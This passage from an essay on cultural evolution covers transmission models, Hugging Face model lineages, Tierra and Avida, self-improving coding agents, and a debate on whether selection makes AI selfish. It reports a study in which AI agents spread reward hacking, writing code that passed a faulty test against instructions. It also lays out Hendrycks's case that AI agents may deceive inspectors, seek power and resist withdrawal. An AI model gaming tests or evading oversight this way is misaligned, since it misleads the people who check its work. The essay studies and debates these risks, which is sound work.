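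Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman had modeled these routes of transmission by 1981. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they showed that horizontal transmission changes a culture faster than transmission from parent to child. This is plausible because a human generation takes decades, while a colleague can pass on a technique in an afternoon.

### Inheriting an improvement

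A blacksmith's children do not inherit the muscles he built up at the forge, but they can inherit his improved tongs and the knowledge of how to make them. Tenet 5 excludes this kind of inheritance. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson called it guided variation and made it central to their theory in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). People learn a practice from someone else, then improve it by trial and error or by thinking about it, and others learn the improved version. Boyd and Richerson distinguished this from biased transmission, in which people do not improve practices but are more likely to adopt some existing ones than others.

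A small calculation shows how differently the two behave. Suppose there are two methods of making a tool, one better than the other, and *p* is the share of toolmakers who use the better one. Under guided variation, each newcomer copies someone at random, and a fraction *a* of those who picked up the worse method then discover the better one. The new share is

*p*′ = *p* + *a*(1 − *p*)

Under biased transmission, newcomers discover nothing, but those who meet both methods tend to choose the better one. If *B* is the strength of this preference, the new share is

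*p*′ = *p* + *Bp*(1 − *p*)

The extra *p* is there because people can't choose a method that nobody uses. When *a* and *B* are both 0.1, the better method gains the following in one generation.

| Share already using the better method | Gain from guided variation | Gain from biased transmission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10 points | None |
| 1% | 9.9 points | 0.1 points |
| 50% | 5 points | 2.5 points |
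| 99% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |

The better method grows from 1 per cent to a majority in seven generations under guided variation, and in 48 under biased transmission. Biased transmission works like natural selection and needs existing variation. Guided variation can produce a new version, which selection could not do for the three programs in the Price equation example. But guided variation requires people who can find and recognise improvements.

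Biased transmission requires less of learners, especially in what Boyd and Richerson called indirect bias, where learners choose whom to copy instead of what to copy. *Model 4*, from a modelling tutorial by the cultural evolution researcher Alex Mesoudi, gives the examples of copying successful or old people. The copied trait need not be what made someone successful, so useless habits can spread too. People may build ever larger mansions because prestigious people have them, which the Open Encyclopedia describes as a cultural counterpart to the peacock's tail.

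Selection and biased transformation are hard to tell apart in real data. Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, simulated a population whose members each have a trait value between 0 and 100, starting at about 10. Each newcomer copies either the best member of the previous generation or a random one, then alters the value a little. The population climbed to the top of the range both when newcomers copied the best member and altered the value at random, and when they copied at random but their alterations leaned upwards. So a tool's spread is not evidence that selection caused it. Mesoudi criticises a study of past-tense verbs for inferring selection from the spread of regular forms.

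He also notes that researchers have matched the two processes to the two terms of the Price equation, selection to the first and transformation to the second. The match is only rough because, unless selection is very weak, the second term also includes other influences, such as changes in the environment.

### Copied or rebuilt

In these models a learner starts by copying someone. The anthropologist Dan Sperber has long objected that people often don't copy at all. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, give the example of a student who takes notes at a lecture and corrects the lecturer's spelling mistake without thinking. A child who learns the word "dog" can imitate the sound but has to work out the meaning, which can't be observed. Claidière et al. call transmission preservative to the extent that it keeps what the learner received, and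 constructive to the extent that the learner rebuilds it.

Rebuilding can stabilise a tradition if everyone rebuilds in the same direction. The spelling mistake disappears from the students' notes because they all know the correct spelling. Claidière and colleagues call the forms on which people converge "attractors". To show how attraction differs from selection, they imagine a community that has borrowed the Latin word "data". Some people pronounce it "dar-ta", as in Latin, and others "day-ta", which fits English better. The numbers below are how many new uses of each pronunciation result from one present use.

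| | New "dar-ta" | New "day-ta" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each "dar-ta" now | 5 | 4 |
| Each "day-ta" now | 0.1 | 5 |

Each use of "dar-ta" or "day-ta" leads to 5 new uses of the same pronunciation, so neither is better at reproducing itself. But people who hear "dar-ta" often say "day-ta" afterwards, and the reverse is rare. Each use of "dar-ta" leads to 4 uses of "day-ta", while each use of "day-ta" leads to an average of 0.1 uses of "dar-ta". Even if almost everyone says "dar-ta" at first, the community settles at 14 per cent "dar-ta" and 86 per cent "day-ta". This mixture is stable because 14 uses of "dar-ta" and 86 of "day-ta" lead to 14 × 5 + 86 × 0.1 = 78.6 new uses of "dar-ta" and 14 × 4 + 86 × 5 = 486 of "day-ta", which is again about 14 per cent to 86.

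If the conversion rates were close to zero, only the two 5s would matter, and the table would describe ordinary selection with a little mutation. Claidière and colleagues therefore treat selection as a special case of attraction, and guided variation as one kind of construction among several. They add that attraction describes a pattern but does not explain it. Unless one also finds the cause, such as the sound system of English, "attractor" is just another name for whatever became common.

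Boyd had already answered part of this objection. Henrich and Boyd (2002) built models in which individuals copy very inaccurately, and found that a population can still preserve its practices accurately and improve them cumulatively. This can happen, for example, when learners consult several people, whose separate errors then cancel out. If they are right, Sterelny's demand for high-fidelity inheritance applies to the population rather than to each act of copying.

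How much of a technology is copied and how much is rebuilt depends on what the borrower has access to. Someone who has a program's files can copy them exactly. A competitor who has seen only the finished product must rebuild it, and will probably do so using the same engineering habits and the same physics as everyone else. Two airliners may look alike because one company copied the other or because both tested their designs in similar wind tunnels.

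### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School studied sideways transmission experimentally in AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade them to get round the tests. An agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code and failing or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass. Across 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid varied what the agents could see of each other's work.

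In the first experiment, agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and nothing was labelled "accepted". Vaid planted one agent that always cheated, and on one problem cheating rose from 11 per cent in the next round to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest.

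Vaid did not change the models' weights, but a difference in behaviour still spread between agents through what they read, without any agent having descendants. The cornet valves spread in much the same way.

The agents' choices also look like biased transmission. Vaid showed them the same cheat with different labels, and they imitated it far more often when the record marked it as accepted. Adding one line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance cut imitation from 96 to 68 per cent. The results also support Sperber's view. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, even when it had seen a working example. Some agents cheated without an example. When told only that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and had not been told this. The faulty test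 and the promise of acceptance were apparently enough to lead agents to the same solution independently, so some of the cheating in the networks may not have come from neighbours.

This inheritance was short-lived, though. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70 per cent against 32). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39 per cent against 32. On another problem in the networks, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule. The model mattered too. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and when Vaid showed an accepted cheat to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The experiments show that a behaviour can pass sideways between AI agents, but nobody has yet shown such a behaviour accumulating improvements as it spreads.

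### Variation with a direction

In the modern synthesis, mutation is random, meaning that useful mutations do not become more frequent because an organism needs them. There is now enough data on AI models to look for the effects of purpose on variation. Hugging Face is a website where developers publish models for others to use and adapt. Many developers adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data, and they usually record which model they started from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected 1.86 million models and used these records to draw family trees. One model from IBM had 146 descendants over five generations.

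Laufer and colleagues then measured how similar relatives are, and found that siblings are more alike than parent and child. Random changes would produce the opposite pattern. If a parent has 100 traits and each child changes 10 of them at random, parent and child share 90 traits, while two siblings share only about 81 because each has changed independently. Siblings can be more alike than parent and child if they all change in the same direction. For example, if every child changed the same 10 traits in the same way, the siblings would be identical but still differ from their parent.

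Individual traits show the direction of change more clearly. In 15 per cent of 320,065 recorded cases of descent, the child model had a different licence from its parent. The changes mostly ran from restrictive commercial licences towards more open ones, sometimes against the terms of the original. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the same agreement, yet many derivatives carry a licence without such a condition. Laufer and colleagues found an order for the 20 most common licences that 84 per cent of the changes followed, whereas about half of random changes would follow any given order. Models also changed from supporting many languages to English alone.

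However, these "genes" are only the labels and descriptions that accompany a model, not its weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so comparing weights might well show the ordinary pattern. Some of the resemblance between siblings may also come from fine-tuning software that fills in descriptions automatically. About 30 per cent of derivative models have a description that mentions automatic generation. In Sperber's terms, the software would be a factor of attraction, because it makes the descriptions converge even though no sibling copied another.

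The trees also can't show how much developers borrow from other lineages. Laufer and colleagues left merged models, which have two or more parents, out of the similarity analysis. Merges are rare on the site, but when a developer takes only a training method or an idea from another model, that model isn't recorded as a parent.

### New combinations of old parts

Tenet 4 is that variation is slight and gradual, but inventors can take much larger steps by joining parts that already work. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) measured how often inventors did this in United States patents from 1790 to 2010. The patent office gives each patent one or more of about 161,000 codes, which identify the technologies responsible for its novelty. Youn and colleagues counted a patent with several codes as a combination.

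Seventy-seven per cent of all patents had at least two technology codes. In the nineteenth century nearly half had only one, but that share has fallen to about 12 per cent. New codes became much rarer after about 1870, while new combinations kept appearing at a steady rate. Roughly 60 per cent of patents introduced a combination that no earlier patent had used, and the rest reused an old one. Youn and colleagues put the chance of hitting the same combination twice by random choice at about one in 10,000, so the reuse shows that inventors do not search at random.

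Some of the slowdown in new codes may arise because examiners who create a code also apply it to older patents. A technology recognised only in 1950 can therefore have its first appearance dated to 1880. The finding about combinations seems less vulnerable to this problem, although it also depends on how finely examiners divide technologies.

Animals also recombine genes, and tenet 2 allows for this. But sexual reproduction shuffles versions of the same genes within one species, whereas an inventor can join functions that developed separately. The polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA in a test tube, needs both precise control of heating and cooling and ways of isolating short pieces of DNA. A random change this large would almost certainly break an organism, but an engineer can predict which parts will fit together, and those parts have usually worked elsewhere.

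Still, many inventors combine closely related technologies. The patent office groups its technology codes into 474 classes, and about half of recent patents with more than one code combine codes from a single class. Even the patent on recombinant DNA, a major invention, has 20 of its 24 codes in one class. Inventors take "large steps" in the sense that they add whole working parts at once, but they don't start afresh each time.

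Guided variation only partly describes how technology varies. In the simple model, people move towards a better method that was there to be found from the beginning. But inventions can also be combined, and each can become part of later ones, so the set of possible improvements keeps growing. The simple model can explain why tongs get better at gripping, but it cannot represent the change when someone connects them to a motor.

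### Fracchia and Lewontin's objection

Lewontin expected in 1970 that his conditions would apply to cultural inheritance, but by 1999 he was one of the sharpest critics of the idea. In "Does Culture Evolve?", he and the historian Joseph Fracchia argued that biologists who model culture invent convenient rules for how people acquire it and how its elements survive. A gene comes from one parent or the other in a known way, whereas people pick up culture from family, school, work, the media and the street all at once. Fracchia and Lewontin doubted that any simple model of transmission could capture this. They agreed that culture has a history but could not see what anyone gained by calling that history evolution.

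The sociologist W. G. Runciman replied in *Culture does evolve* (2005) that studying particular histories is compatible with looking for general explanations. Evolutionary biologists do both when they study species, and he thought evolutionary theory had shown that students of culture can too. Fracchia and Lewontin answered that he had given them no reason to change their minds. Runciman then wrote that they had refuted none of his three main objections and had ignored his suggestion that evolutionary game theory shows the value of Darwinian methods particularly clearly. He granted that it was too soon to say how much the theory would contribute to social science.

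Their complaint about transmission is serious for cornets, because a historian often has to guess who had seen whose instrument. It is weaker for Hugging Face, where developers record a model's parent and anyone can count how often a licence changes. The evolutionary approach was also useful there, because the finding that siblings were more alike was only surprising given biology's prediction about parents and siblings. But Laufer and colleagues' explanation for the licence changes, that developers' liking for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement, is a hypothesis about people's motives. A historian could have proposed it without mentioning evolution, and would test it the same way, by asking the developers.

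### What the extended synthesis adds

The extended evolutionary synthesis removes the ban in tenet 5, but models of cultural inheritance already covered learning from peers and the inheritance of acquired improvements. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's book and Boyd and Richerson's were both at least twenty years old when the movement began. The extended synthesis also claims that development makes some variants more likely than others, which is a useful parallel to Sperber's claim about learners. For technology, though, cultural evolution theory had already explained most of what the modern synthesis could not, and attraction explains a little more.

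The remaining factor is design. The philosopher Tim Lewens argues in *Cultural Selection* that one can explain without cultural selection how practices improve, and recommends explanations that combine selection with attraction and leave room for human agency. That advice fits the evidence from patents and AI models, where people's purposes affect both which variants appear and which ones others adopt. Following it also means giving up on a general rule like Mendel's. Researchers have to measure the biases of each group of learners separately, and measurements of AI agents may be out of date as soon as the developer releases a new model.

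## Evolution experiments inside computers

Researchers can't rerun the history of the cornet without the borrowing to see what difference it made, but they can do something close to this with computer programs. They can let a program copy itself with occasional errors, record every descendant, and then start again with one condition changed. The idea of evolving machines predates these experiments. According to Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, Alan Turing suggested in the 1950s that intelligent machines might be too difficult to design, and that mutation and selective reproduction could produce them instead.

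In the usual method, a master program keeps a list of candidate solutions, scores them, and copies the best ones with small random changes. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the biologist Thomas Ray objected that such candidates can't copy themselves, so the programmer has to decide in advance what counts as success. He built a system called Tierra in which programs copied themselves and nobody scored them.

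### Tierra

Almost any random change breaks ordinary machine code, so Ray simulated a computer with a language that tolerated random changes better. The language had only 32 instructions, and programs referred to places in the code by pattern instead of by numerical address. A jump instruction came with a short string of 0s and 1s, and the system searched nearby memory for the complementary string, much as a protein binds to another protein whose surface fits its own.

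Ray wrote one program in this language, the ancestor, which was 80 instructions long and did nothing except reproduce:

1. It found the markers at its beginning and end and subtracted one address from the other to get its length.
2. It reserved a free block of memory of that length.
3. It ran its copy procedure, a stretch of its own code that copied the 80 instructions into the new block one at a time.
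4. It divided. The copy received a simulated processor of its own and began at step 1, while the parent went back to step 2.

The memory had room for 60,000 instructions, and the programs took turns using the real computer's processor. After about 400,000 executed instructions, some 375 programs filled 80 per cent of the memory, and a routine that Ray called the reaper began deleting programs. It generally deleted the oldest first, but programs that made many errors moved up the queue. Once deletion began, programs that copied themselves faster tended to leave more descendants. Variation came from random changes to single bits, about one for every 10,000 instructions executed and one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

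Parasites usually appeared within a few million instructions, and a single changed bit could produce one. The ancestor's copy procedure began with the marker 1100. If a mutation changed this to 1110, the marker for the end of the program, the mutant calculated its length as 45 and copied only its first 45 instructions. Its offspring had no copy procedure and could not reproduce alone. But Ray had only prevented programs from overwriting each other, not from running each other's code. When the short program called for a copy procedure, the system found one in a neighbouring program and ran it.

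The parasites had less code to copy, so they multiplied and displaced their hosts until most parasites had no host within reach. Those parasites could not reproduce, the reaper deleted them, and the hosts recovered. Ray saw the same cycles that ecologists' equations predict for predators and prey.

Some 79-instruction programs evolved resistance. When Ray put a parasite between two of them, it reproduced a little and soon disappeared. Later a 51-instruction parasite appeared that could coexist with the resistant type, although 14 other parasites of the same length could not. Other hosts, called "hyper-parasites", let a parasite run their copy procedure but reset its processor so that it then copied the hyper-parasite instead. The hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct. Their descendants included 61-instruction programs that could reproduce only beside similar neighbours, and then 27-instruction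 cheats that exploited this cooperation. The University of Delaware's Messenger reported that the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor.

Ray had not programmed any of these relationships, but the conditions he set affected which programs succeeded. Short programs had an advantage if every program got an equal turn on the processor, but he could remove it by making turns proportional to length. In long runs with proportional turns, programs of about 80 instructions dominated for at least 178 million executed instructions, then abruptly gave way to programs of 400 to 800 instructions. Two such populations later died out. At Ray's mutation rates, copying 80 instructions introduces an error 3 to 8 per cent of the time, while copying 1,000 introduces between 0.4 and 1 error on average. Ray suspected that the longer programs could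 no longer breed true, which would make the die-offs examples of error catastrophe.

### Avida

Tierra's programs became better at reproducing and at exploiting each other, but the system rewarded no other abilities. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) asked whether random mutation could produce a complicated ability that is useful only when many parts work together. They used Avida, a similar system in which programs gained extra processor time, or "energy", by performing logic functions.

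Each population began with 3,600 copies of a hand-written program that could reproduce but not perform any logic functions. The program had 50 instructions, 35 of which did nothing. About one in five new copies contained a mutation, and each new copy replaced a neighbour or its own parent. The programs received strings of 32 binary digits as input. Their language contained a single logic operation, NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1, so the programs had to build every other logic function from it.

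The researchers rewarded nine functions, and the reward doubled with each additional NAND a function required. The simplest two doubled a program's energy. The hardest, EQU, which outputs 1 wherever two strings agree, needs at least five NANDs and multiplied the energy by 32. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions.

| Functions that earned energy | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
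| --- | --- | --- |
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All but one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

Populations with no reward for simpler functions tried 21.5 million different programs on average, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned energy. Despite the larger number of attempts, selection did not favor keeping the simpler functions from which EQU could be built. In one successful population that Lenski and colleagues examined closely, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of those also served simpler functions. No particular simpler function was essential, since EQU evolved at least once under each of the 36 reduced reward schemes.

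Some steps toward EQU lowered fitness. In the same population, the mutation just before EQU appeared cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. EQU also depended on a harmful mutation in two of the other 22 populations that evolved it.

Lenski and colleagues expected the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding the simpler functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such useful intermediate stages. That reply is a good answer to someone who doubts that random mutation and selection could produce an eye. It is less helpful for predicting what other programs will evolve, because few environments are likely to reward intermediate stages so heavily. The rewards multiplied, so a program that performed all nine functions got more than 33 million times the energy of an equally long program that performed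 none.

The strategies that succeed can change even when the measure of success is fixed. Floreano and Keller describe experiments with small wheeled robots, in which the "genes" set the connections of a simple neural network. Predators scored by catching prey quickly, and prey by escaping for as long as possible. The prey evolved to drive fast, the predators then evolved to intercept them, and the prey in turn evolved to wait and back away. The populations went through a series of such strategies without settling on any. The experimenters chose the scoring rule, but how well a strategy scored depended on how the other population behaved.

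### Language models as a source of variation

In recent systems, a language model writes the new variants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces the approach to Evolution through Large Models, a system that used models trained on code as "intelligent mutation operators". The model reads a program and suggests a change that might improve it, and the system then tests the result.

The best-known example is Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). A user supplies a problem description, a starting program and an evaluator program that scores answers. Google's Gemini models rewrite some of the better programs found so far, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the best ones go into the next round. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system also preserves some variety, for instance by letting separate "island" populations evolve,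 so that one early success does not take over.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known solution about 75 per cent of the time and improved on it in 20 per cent. It also cut training time by 1 per cent for Gemini, the family of models that writes AlphaEvolve's variants. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that by May 2026 engineers were regularly using the system to design the company's AI chips.

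AlphaEvolve evolves programs to solve problems that people give it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system in which the program that makes the changes also evolves. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues used tests instead.

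Their system evolves coding agents. Each consists of a language model and a scaffold, the ordinary code that gives the model its tools and tells it how to work. Only the scaffold changes, while the model's weights stay fixed. The system starts with one simple agent in an archive and repeats a loop:

1. It picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores are more likely to become parents and those with many children less likely, but every agent has some chance.
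2. The parent's test logs go to a language model, which proposes a feature to add.
3. The parent writes this feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive, provided it can still edit code.

Over 80 rounds, the best score on a subset of SWE-bench, a set of problems from real Python projects, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. A separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had acquired better editing tools and had begun to attempt a task several times and choose the best result. These changes also helped a different model. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the older Claude model used in the run, the original agent scored 19 per cent on SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent scored 59.5 per cent.

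As in Avida, the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent included steps backwards, with two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents. The archive made this possible because lower-scoring agents could still produce offspring.

### Stronger successors

The Darwin Gödel Machine changes an agent in response to one of its failures. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, added two kinds of comparison. The model can compare one agent's results on several tasks to find a recurring weakness, or it can compare agents from different lineages on the same task, and the weaker agent then adapts what worked for the other to its own code.

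With an open-weight Qwen model, this raised the score on 60 Polyglot tasks from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, an intermediate system that favours parents whose descendants have done well, reached 77.9 per cent with the same number of tests and edits. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the new system improved from 68.3 to 78.3 per cent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 73.3 per cent. When Liu and colleagues removed the comparison between lineages, the new system's Polyglot score fell to 74.6 per cent. They did few repeat runs, so the exact size of these differences is uncertain. The scores also can't be compared directly with those of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which used weaker models.

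In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agents rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements, which the Darwin Gödel Machine had kept fixed. Their system made similar gains in programming and also worked on other tasks, such as predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper and writing the reward rules for training a simulated robot. The agents developed ways of remembering earlier results and tracking performance, and some of these helped on a new kind of task.

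### Random mutation compared with informed changes

A simple model from Liu and colleagues shows why informed changes need fewer attempts. Suppose an agent has 100 parts, five of them faulty. A random change hits a faulty part 5 per cent of the time, and even then it will seldom be the right repair. Now suppose the agent fails a task that depends on ten parts, one of them faulty. A model that knows which parts the task uses has a 10 per cent chance of picking the faulty one. If a second failure shows that the fault must be in one of two parts, the chance rises to 50 per cent. In general,

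chance of a repair = *s* × (faulty parts among the suspects / number of suspects)

where *s* is the chance that the model repairs a faulty part once it has picked it. If *s* is 0.8, the second failure raises the chance of a repair from 8 to 40 per cent.

The systems built on language models tried far fewer variants than Avida. An average Avida population tried 12.2 million programs, while the Darwin Gödel Machine made 80 new agents in a run and Liu and colleagues' system made 24. These counts make the newer systems look more efficient than they are, because their language models had already learned from a vast amount of code that people had written and tested, so much of the trial and error took place before the experiment began. Each attempt also takes far longer, and a single SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks.

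If informed variation made every change an improvement, selection would be unnecessary, because one could keep the latest version. *Hyperagents* includes a test of this, in which each new agent replaced its predecessor and there was no archive to choose from. The median score was 0 on predicting paper decisions and 0.116 on robot rewards, compared with 0.710 and 0.372 for the full system. Results varied widely over the five runs, and the paper-prediction score started at 0 partly because the first agent gave answers in the wrong format. Still, choosing among variants apparently contributed a great deal. Improving the procedure that writes the variants apparently did too, since keeping that procedure fixed gave scores of 0 and 0.213.

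These systems therefore combine guided variation with selection, but the selection is unusual. A successful bacterium's descendants can crowd out other lineages, whereas in the Darwin Gödel Machine, each extra child makes its parent less likely to produce another, and weak agents stay in the archive indefinitely. The designers chose this rule because it helps the search.

### What people still supplied

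| | Source of variants | What does the copying | What determines success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tierra | Random errors | The program itself | Speed, errors and neighbours, under Ray's rules for time and memory |
| Avida | Random errors | The program itself | Speed of copying and a table of rewards |
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini models | The surrounding system | An evaluator, usually the user's |
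| Darwin Gödel Machine | A language model and the parent's scaffold | The surrounding system | A benchmark and a fixed rule for choosing parents |

Tierra and Avida show that selection does not need carbon, because their programs meet all of Lewontin's conditions. But Ray and Lenski's team wrote the first self-copying programs by hand, so neither experiment shows how such programs might arise without a programmer. The experimenters also supplied the processor time. Ray designed Tierra so that its programs would be inert data outside their simulated computer, because he worried that programs evolving in real machine code could become viruses that were hard to eradicate.

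Machines that reproduced physically would also have to make their own parts. Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk (2012), in *Embodied artificial evolution*, reviewed attempts at self-reproducing machines and found that none could yet make complex functional components. Software agents avoid this problem as long as someone else builds the computers they run on.

In the newer systems, people also choose the test, which can take much of the effort. Google DeepMind set up most of its mathematical experiments in hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Some researchers are trying to relax this control. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) cites a "Red Queen Gödel Machine" in which the agents and their evaluators evolve together. Whether such work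 is a step towards evolution outside human control is disputed, and *Hyperagents* says that its results do not establish unbounded improvement.

Experimenters also have a practical reason to keep control of the test. Ray quoted the theorist Peter Cariani's warning that devices which evolve their own criteria of success might not be useful to us, because their criteria could diverge from ours. Tierra supports this warning, since its programs became very good at copying themselves but did no work for anyone. A company that wants to evolve faster chips therefore has to keep selecting for speed.

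## Whether selection will make AI systems selfish

Google DeepMind's engineers run the whole contest among their programs, so they can reject one that earns its score in the wrong way. No one has that control over AI products, because thousands of companies, armies and private users each decide for their own reasons which systems to buy, adapt, copy or abandon. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that these decisions add up to natural selection, and that this will tend to make AI systems selfish. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich thought this did not follow. In 2026 Müller, Steels and Szathmáry found that reply too reassuring, and by July the two sides were answering each other in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS).

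### The argument from competition

In outline, Hendrycks argues as follows:

1. AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, so natural selection will act on them.
2. Competition between companies and between states will weaken people's control over which traits survive.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits.
4. The mechanisms that make selfish animals cooperate will not make AI systems cooperate with humans.

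Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems of the future will probably be selfish, even if no engineer intends it. If some developers build unselfish systems, others may build selfish ones that outcompete them. According to a more familiar argument, any very capable machine would protect itself and gather resources because doing so helps with almost any goal. Hendrycks's argument does not need that assumption, since selection could spread such behaviour even among systems with no general tendency towards it.

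By "selfish" he means behaviour that helps an agent's own information spread, often at others' expense, whatever the agent intends. His first example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that, without any plan, makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both. In the same sense, he writes, an AI system that automates a job and leaves a worker unemployed is often behaving selfishly, even if it has no concept of a worker. He also counts AI systems as selfish if they help each other but not humans, because similar systems carry similar information.

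The first step of the argument is fairly secure, because Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks expects variation, with many different AI agents instead of a single dominant one, because armies, companies and individuals want different things. He replaces "heredity" with the looser term "retention". Even a model trained from scratch resembles earlier ones, because engineers reuse successful architectures, data and training environments. Fitness will also differ, because systems that are useful, or only seem useful, will spread. An agent that runs a company's daily operations is also harder to switch off than one that is less involved in them, so it is more likely to survive.

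For the second step, Hendrycks imagines a company that tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival that tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has more options and will do better whenever breaking the law is profitable. He also expects companies to stop checking their agents' work, because checking is slow and months may pass without an error. Hendrycks thinks AI developers have already given up some oversight for better performance. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. The systems that overtook it learned for themselves, and engineers accepted not fully understanding them. This is good evidence that buyers and developers will give up transparency for performance, though it does not show that they will accept systems that work against them.

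A small calculation shows what the lawbreaking example depends on. Suppose lawbreaking agents earn 5 per cent more than law-abiding ones in each round of business, and companies copy agents in proportion to their earnings. From 1 per cent of the market, the lawbreakers reach half in about 94 rounds. Now suppose inspectors catch a share *q* of them in each round and withdraw them. Relative to law-abiding agents, their numbers change each round by a factor of

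1.05 × (1 − *q*)

which is less than 1 if *q* is above about 4.8 per cent. Competition favours the lawbreakers only if inspection is weak. Hendrycks expects it to be weak, because agents may deceive their inspectors and because companies may come to depend on an agent too much to withdraw it.

### Why kinship and reciprocity might not help

Selfish animals often cooperate, so Hendrycks asks whether their reasons for doing so would also protect humans from selfish AI systems. One reason is reciprocity, in which an animal helps another that will return the favour. But people rarely cooperate with ravens, because ravens have little to offer them. He thinks AI systems far more capable than humans would likewise have little to gain from cooperating with us, but would still have good reasons to cooperate with each other.

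Another reason is kinship. A gene for helping relatives can spread because the relatives may carry it too. According to Hamilton's rule, it spreads when

*r* × *b* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* the benefit to the relative and *r* their relatedness, which is one half for full siblings. Helping a brother therefore pays if he gains more than twice what the helper loses. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it.) Between humans and AI systems *r* is practically zero, so no benefit to humans would be large enough. Kin selection would more likely make AI systems favour each other.

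He is no more hopeful about competition between groups. Chimpanzees help members of their own troop and attack other troops, and a group of only AI systems might do better than one that also includes humans. He also doesn't think we can count on intelligent systems to discover morality and act on it. They might conclude, for example, that they should maximise total pleasure, and that replacing humans with AI systems is the most efficient way to do it.

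The point about reciprocity applies to future AI systems. Today's systems need people to supply their chips and electricity, so they are not yet in the position we are in with the ravens. The point about kinship seems right, but animals can be gentle with us without being closely related to us. Most dogs are, because their breeders wanted gentle dogs.

The definition of "selfish" is also a problem. If it covers anything that helps a system spread at someone's expense, then a spelling checker that puts proofreaders out of work is selfish, and the third step is easy to grant. The conclusion is alarming only if selfish systems also deceive people, seek power and resist being switched off. Hendrycks acknowledges in an appendix that selfishness in his sense does not imply power-seeking or self-preservation, since an agent may spread its information better by giving resources to its offspring or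 even by sacrificing itself. He therefore needs a further premise, that deception and power-seeking would help AI systems spread in the environment they face. That depends on buyers, regulators and inspectors, and does not follow from Lewontin's conditions.

### Breeding for docility

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet the minimal conditions for natural selection. They object that Hendrycks establishes natural selection in this broad sense, which includes selection by breeders, and then predicts traits typical only of blind selection, where nobody is choosing. Hendrycks deliberately ignored the difference because, he argued, people under competitive pressure choose what keeps them competitive instead of what they would ideally like. In his view, nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection.

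The philosophers reply that domestication shows why the difference matters. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, so house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Breeders of many kinds of dog selected for meekness and obedience, and when dogs attacked people, their owners often killed them or kept them from breeding. These dogs varied in temperament, inherited it and left different numbers of offspring, so they met Lewontin's conditions, and selection made them less aggressive. Companies likewise choose which AI systems to develop and release, and they have reasons to drop those that seem deceitful or power-seeking.

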